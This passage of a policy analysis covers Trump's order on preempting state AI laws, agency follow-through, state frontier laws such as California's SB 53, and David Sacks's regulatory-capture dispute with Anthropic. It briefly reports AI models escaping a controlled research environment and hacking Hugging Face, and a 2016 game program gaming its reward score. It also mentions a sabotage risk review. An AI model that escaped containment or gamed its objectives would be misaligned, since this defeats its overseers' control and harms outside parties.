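The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Trump left room for further exemptions. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. However, the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried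 to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### What the agencies did

Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) predicted that the order's practical effect would depend on the courts and on the agencies carrying it out, and those agencies were mostly late.

The Justice Department met its deadline and had created the task force by 9 January 2026, according to a CBS News report cited in Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against a Colorado law, SB 24-205. The law required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias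 law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government directly joined a case against a state AI law.

The department argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection by making companies prevent even unintended differences in outcome by race and sex, while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The order had named two other grounds, interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, before adding a catch-all for laws that were "otherwise unlawful". The choice of equal protection suggests that government lawyers thought the other two grounds were weaker, at least against this law. The department's announcement didn't mention the new task force, so it is unclear how involved the task force was in the case.

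Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect. The new version, SB 26-189, mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps decide something important about them, and to explain an adverse decision within 30 days. This is the closest the federal campaign has come to success, but industry had been pressing Colorado for changes since 2024, and the state had already delayed the law once.

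The Commerce Department missed its March deadline. Neither the list of state laws nor the broadband notice was public when the law firm Proskauer reviewed the order in April (*What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*). The delay held up the FCC, whose 90 days start only when the list appears. Carr had said the day after the signing that the commission would start a proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). He later told lawmakers that he was "open-minded" about where it would lead, according to FedScoop. The commission's authority is doubtful. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general, including those of Tennessee and Utah, told the commission that it had no power to preempt state AI laws (Robinson+Cole, *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*). California's attorney general,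 Rob Bonta, was among them and accused the administration of trying to limit states' ability to protect their residents (California Attorney General, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

Delays in the broadband program have held up the threat to withhold states' funding. About $21 billion remained in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, and the order targeted "non-deployment" funds, or money for purposes other than building networks. In March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance on how states could spend the money and which states might lose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

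In September the agency decided to spend part of the money on connecting homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. One expert put the cost at between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Spending that much would leave between a quarter and nearly half of the pool unavailable as leverage against states. The agency won't issue guidance on other uses until it has a better idea of the cost, and its timetable for the new round could run into June 2027. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of September.

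The FTC issued its statement on 1 July, almost four months late and only as a proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC (2026) reasoned that a company may deceive customers if it distorts an AI system's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. A state law that forces the company to do so would then conflict with federal law, which would override it. Colorado was again the example, although the state had already repealed those rules, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

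Another weakness in the theory is that, if the deception lies in hiding the change, a company could obey both the state and the FTC by telling its customers about it. Courts also don't have to treat a policy statement as law.

The White House published the legislative framework in March 2026, Sacks's last month in the post. It urged Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. It also said Congress should let rights holders bargain collectively for payment from AI companies and should create federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas of people (IAPP's *A View from DC*).

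### The case for preemption and the objections

Trump gave several reasons for the order, and their strength depends on the kind of state law. He argued that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This is a fair worry about laws on everyday uses of AI. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide might have to follow different definitions, notices and deadlines in every state, without a legal department to keep track of them.

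The patchwork argument is weak against state laws on frontier models, because those laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. States also copy one another, which makes the patchwork less varied. ABC News reported that the Illinois bill used elements of the California and New York laws. But the laws still differ in ways that matter for compliance. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours.

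Trump also argued that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models. He said Colorado's law, for example, might force a model to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. But the law dealt with decisions such as who gets a loan or a job, which often have no single true answer. Correcting a model that learned from skewed records could even make it more accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Federal officials would have to do that to decide which outputs had been truthful before a state intervened. The equal protection claim against Colorado avoids this problem and is stronger. Neither argument applies to a law that doesn't affect a model's outputs.

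The complaint Sacks developed most was that states regulate beyond their borders. He wrote on X that AI is plainly interstate commerce because a model may be developed in one state, trained in another and delivered to users over the internet. This is a good argument for Congress's power to regulate AI, but it does not show that states lack that power. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state law is not unconstitutional merely because it changes what companies do elsewhere. A challenger normally has to show that the law discriminates against outsiders or burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state's residents.

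Many Republicans also object to preemption on principle. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a frequent critic of preemption, pointed out that an executive order cannot override a state legislature. Governors like him believe one reason to have states is that they can act first when Congress does not.

Trump's last reason was competition with China. He said that letting states add rules to such an important industry was too risky in a race for AI supremacy. But the state frontier laws don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so any delay they cause should be small. The federal government caused the best-known interruptions of 2026, to Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in June. Supporters of preemption can reply that states may pass stricter laws. California's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

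Conservative family groups worry about what would replace the state laws, particularly those that protect children from chatbots. Sacks answered with the carve-out for child safety, but this did not satisfy the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. In September 2026 it signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that asked for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models. The signers wanted states to be able to add to these requirements, and warned against trading "strong state laws" for "weaker federal standards".

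### California's SB 53 under the order's tests

California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Its frontier AI law, SB 53, is a useful test of how far the order could reach because it has little in common with the Colorado law that the administration repeatedly cited.

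SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model seriously helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines reach $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer of that size.

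The order does not define "onerous", so the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which state laws to list. SB 53 requires paperwork and lets developers write their own safety rules, which looks close to "minimally burdensome". But an official who thinks states should not regulate frontier models at all could still list it.

*Does it change truthful outputs?* It does not regulate what a model tells its users, so the FTC's theory doesn't apply.

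SB 53 is most vulnerable to the claim that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, because it makes companies publish documents. Courts usually allow states to require factual disclosures from businesses, but in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Musk's company X against a California law that made social media platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise an opinion on a disputed subject. California could answer that SB 53 only requires companies to describe their own safety procedures. The incident reports it requires, which go to a state office, should be easier to defend.

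California's law is hard to challenge as an excessive burden on interstate commerce. The frameworks developers publish under it have effects nationwide, but it treats Californian and outside developers alike, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

No existing federal regulation preempts SB 53, since none covers the same ground and the federal review of frontier models under the June 2026 order is voluntary. A mandatory FCC standard on reporting and disclosure would overlap directly with SB 53, if the commission had the authority to adopt one.

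The carve-outs might cover SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster, but not its duties on developers, which the White House was free to recommend preempting. The order could therefore place SB 53 on a federal list and put some of California's broadband money at risk. The administration would need a favorable court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to override the law itself.

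### Congress and the laws due in January 2027

The House came closest to producing that statute in June 2026, with a draft called the Great American AI Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption could displace all three state frontier laws.

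That was a more generous offer than the moratorium, since states would have lost their power for a shorter time and the public would have gained federal rules in exchange. It still drew strong criticism from key members of both parties. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

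By December the debate had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan that Obernolte had not formally joined. All three would give the federal government power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. The paper called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

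State legislatures kept working on AI laws without waiting for Congress. ABC News reported that state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans, and that the Illinois bill passed with almost no opposition. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026)). The New York law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

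Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, the first in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House has since moved in the same direction. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, more than a year before Illinois requires audits.

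## Sacks's charge that Anthropic and AI safety advocates seek regulatory capture

Sacks also argued against the state laws by accusing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of frightening people about AI so that governments would pass rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. He calls this regulatory capture and has repeatedly accused the company of it since October 2025.

### What counts as capture

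Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that covers them so that it serves them and not the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because it can keep newcomers out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked for more proof than accusers usually give. They said an accuser has to state what the public interest requires, then show that the rule departs from it in the industry's favor and that the industry intended and caused this.

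Lobbying alone does not meet that standard, since companies lobby for good rules as well as bad ones. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, wrote in 1983 about "bootleggers and Baptists", who both wanted laws against selling liquor on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers sold more when the shops were closed. A company can have both kinds of motive, sincerely supporting a rule that also helps it.

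### The dispute of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. He said AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

His evidence was more concrete. Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of recognizing its own situation, and AI tools were starting to write parts of the systems used to build their successors. He also recalled a game-playing program from 2016 that drove a boat in circles, repeatedly setting it on fire, because it scored more points that way than by finishing the race.

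Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, but he did not ask for licensing. His remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" is the closest the speech comes to the strategy Sacks described.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules with thresholds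 to protect start-ups could help everyone.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Neither remark is much evidence for or against Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

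Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller reply on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from California's SB 53. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also denied that Claude was politically biased, in response to Sacks's accusation that the company was pushing "woke AI", which 404 Media reported in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

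Sacks made the same charge against safety advocates. He had been talking about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" since at least the fight over the moratorium, according to a hostile LessWrong commentary, *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*. The suspicion that these groups and Anthropic are close has some basis, since Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, were early investors in the company. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that many nonprofit leaders would speak about Sacks's attacks only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

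Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had fueled federal scrutiny of the company, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and noted that the White House had approved Claude for government use.

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Sacks was still czar when the dispute began, but there is no public evidence that he took part in the decision.

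### Whether the dangers are exaggerated

Sacks's charge of fear-mongering implies that the fear is unjustified. He had already argued this on X on 9 August 2025, writing that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said "Doomers" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores and their makers kept overtaking one another. He still thought the fears were overblown in September 2026, when he said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

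Sacks was right that no single company has pulled far ahead in AI, but many warnings about the technology never assumed that one would. A model can help a criminal or act against its developer's wishes even in a market with five close competitors.

Recent evidence on self-improvement also weakens his case, though it is still a long way from showing a godlike superintelligence. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

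In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and said that an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework. Anthropic's Mythos had already alarmed the administration enough to make it reconsider testing.

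None of this was a catastrophe, and it provides little evidence about the risk of human extinction. But it is hard to attribute to Anthropic's fear-mongering, since the most striking case happened at a competitor, which lost training time because of it.

### How far Anthropic is responsible for the state laws

Sacks's charge has more support on this point than Anthropic's early replies suggested. The company was the only major AI developer to publicly back SB 53. A year later, in a reply to a critic reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had "played a key role" in SB 53 and other state laws, and had argued for a stronger version of the California bill than the one that passed. In February 2026 the company also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Leading the Future, a rival group backed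 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had started with more than $100 million.

"Principally responsible" is still too strong. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, most of them on subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots and hiring. Colorado's law, the one the administration attacked most, dealt with discrimination, not frontier models. When California considered a much stricter frontier bill in 2024, Anthropic did not support it from the start, as a company that wanted the heaviest possible rules would have. It asked for the bill to be narrowed, then said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

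### Whether start-ups pay

Complying with regulation usually costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Sacks's charge depends on frontier AI laws having this effect, but the state frontier laws impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which are Anthropic and a few other large companies. Amodei said in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, Kahn reported.

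Sacks had a stronger case in October 2026, when the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

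A rough calculation supports him. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. At that speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the price will keep falling. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher. A revenue floor, or a compute threshold that rises over time, would address the objection while keeping the rest of the bill.

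Start-ups could also suffer indirectly if a law designed for large developers is later extended to small ones, or if it makes open models harder to release. That was part of Sacks's complaint in August 2026, when he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. He expected long queues for testing and approval, and an advantage for China. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is limited because health inspectors don't have to approve each new dish, though the state AI laws don't require approval either.

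### Benefit and motive

Anthropic may well gain from regulation. Its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, so it can easily afford audits and reports, and customers may prefer a company known for caution. People who want AI regulated also worry about capture, which is a reason to have someone else write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

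The leaked bill is the best evidence that commercial interest shapes what Anthropic asks for. It would have overridden some state laws and required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court, using an independent evaluator's assessment, before it could stop a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government needs to be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, and that the developer would choose the evaluator. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

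Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, and promised to rewrite the preemption clause to give states a larger role. Anthropic was asking for a federal standard that safety advocates found too weak and that its competitors would also have found easier to accept, so if this was regulatory capture, it was close to the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

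Amodei defends his motives by saying that Anthropic has often put caution ahead of its commercial interests. His examples include delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and filtering biology questions so aggressively that the company loses business. He was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose own examples included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of its safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Both men's examples are largely accurate, and a company that believed its own warnings but also wanted to win could have done all of these things. Clark and Amodei's concerns about AI at least predate Anthropic by years, since they were writing about misbehaving AI systems at OpenAI in 2016.

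Benefiting from regulation does not prove that a company supports it for that reason. If it did, Sacks's investments in AI companies would be enough to explain why he opposes regulating them. Even if the motive were proven bad, the warnings could still be true. A bad motive is a reason to discount claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as Clark's sense that AI is a creature coming to life, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

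### "Agree not to build it"

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Because of antitrust law, he wanted the government to mediate, or at least permit, the companies' discussions.

Sacks answered on 12 September that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for the companies to "agree not to build it" (Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He wrote that they should stop pretending to need an antitrust waiver and stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. He added that any demand for rules of their own design would show that they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture" (The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026).

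This is a fair challenge to a company that says its own product may be too dangerous to build. Anthropic can stop without anyone's permission, but it would then fall behind companies that carried on. Amodei therefore wanted a joint slowdown, which raises an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. Lawyers could distinguish an AI slowdown from that case, but the legal risk is real. Sacks told the companies to make an agreement while opposing the waiver that would make it legally safe.

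His alternative to an approval regime is product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product that harms them. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to approve the product first. Liability suits ordinary harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. It also costs a start-up little if its product hurts nobody.

Liability works badly for very large harms, partly because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an Anthropic model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that costly, the expected harm would be $16 billion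 a year, but Anthropic's expected loss in court would be at most about $1 billion, or 6% of the harm. A company that considered only its legal exposure would spend far too little on prevention.

Even that is optimistic, because victims would have to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without this model, and a court might blame the attacker alone. If humanity lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no court left to hear the case. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but insurers can't cover trillions of dollars either.

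Constantin noted that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence. The EU also regulates powerful models directly through its AI Act, so it does not rely on liability alone.

Sacks has a precedent for his fear that approval would displace liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law. Congress can avoid this by saying in the statute that approval is no defense. Cimino said Anthropic's draft preserved state common law on liability.

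### METR's independence

Sacks also told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". AI safety is a small field in which people move between companies, nonprofits and funders, so he had reason to question METR's independence. The question became more pressing in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

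METR's earlier reviews were fairly friendly. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in the spring, found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR was more critical in November, when it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

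An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would have been very unlikely to publish this while the company was preparing to go public. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions against evidence that Anthropic keeps secret. A government evaluator such as the Commerce Department's CAISI would have fewer ties to Anthropic's investors. Sacks's objection to METR is therefore a better argument for government evaluators than for having no evaluators.

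### Attacks from the other side

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers said Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

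Sacks and the organizers both say that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings. Sacks concludes that the warnings are exaggerated, while the organizers think they are justified and want the company to act on them. The statement is also evidence against the idea that a single safety lobby works for Anthropic. The center attacked the company just before it went public, even though Moskovitz was an investor and his money supported Open Philanthropy, which had given the center millions of dollars.

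Amodei went further in a second essay on pacing on 30 November. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a small step toward what Sacks had told it to do. He also asked for mandatory risk assessments, government-mandated testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Under his proposal, regulators could stop a company from developing a more powerful model or using one internally unless it met the safety standard for that level of capability, according to The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026).

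The column asked why officials would judge these systems any better than the people who build them, given Amodei's admission that developers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them. This lack of understanding is a serious problem for any regulator, though equally for a company that decides by itself when a model is safe. Amodei's proposal is much closer than anything in the state laws to the approval regime Sacks fears. Sacks lobbied against the executive order in May, warning that a voluntary review might become compulsory, and Amodei was now asking Congress to make it compulsory.
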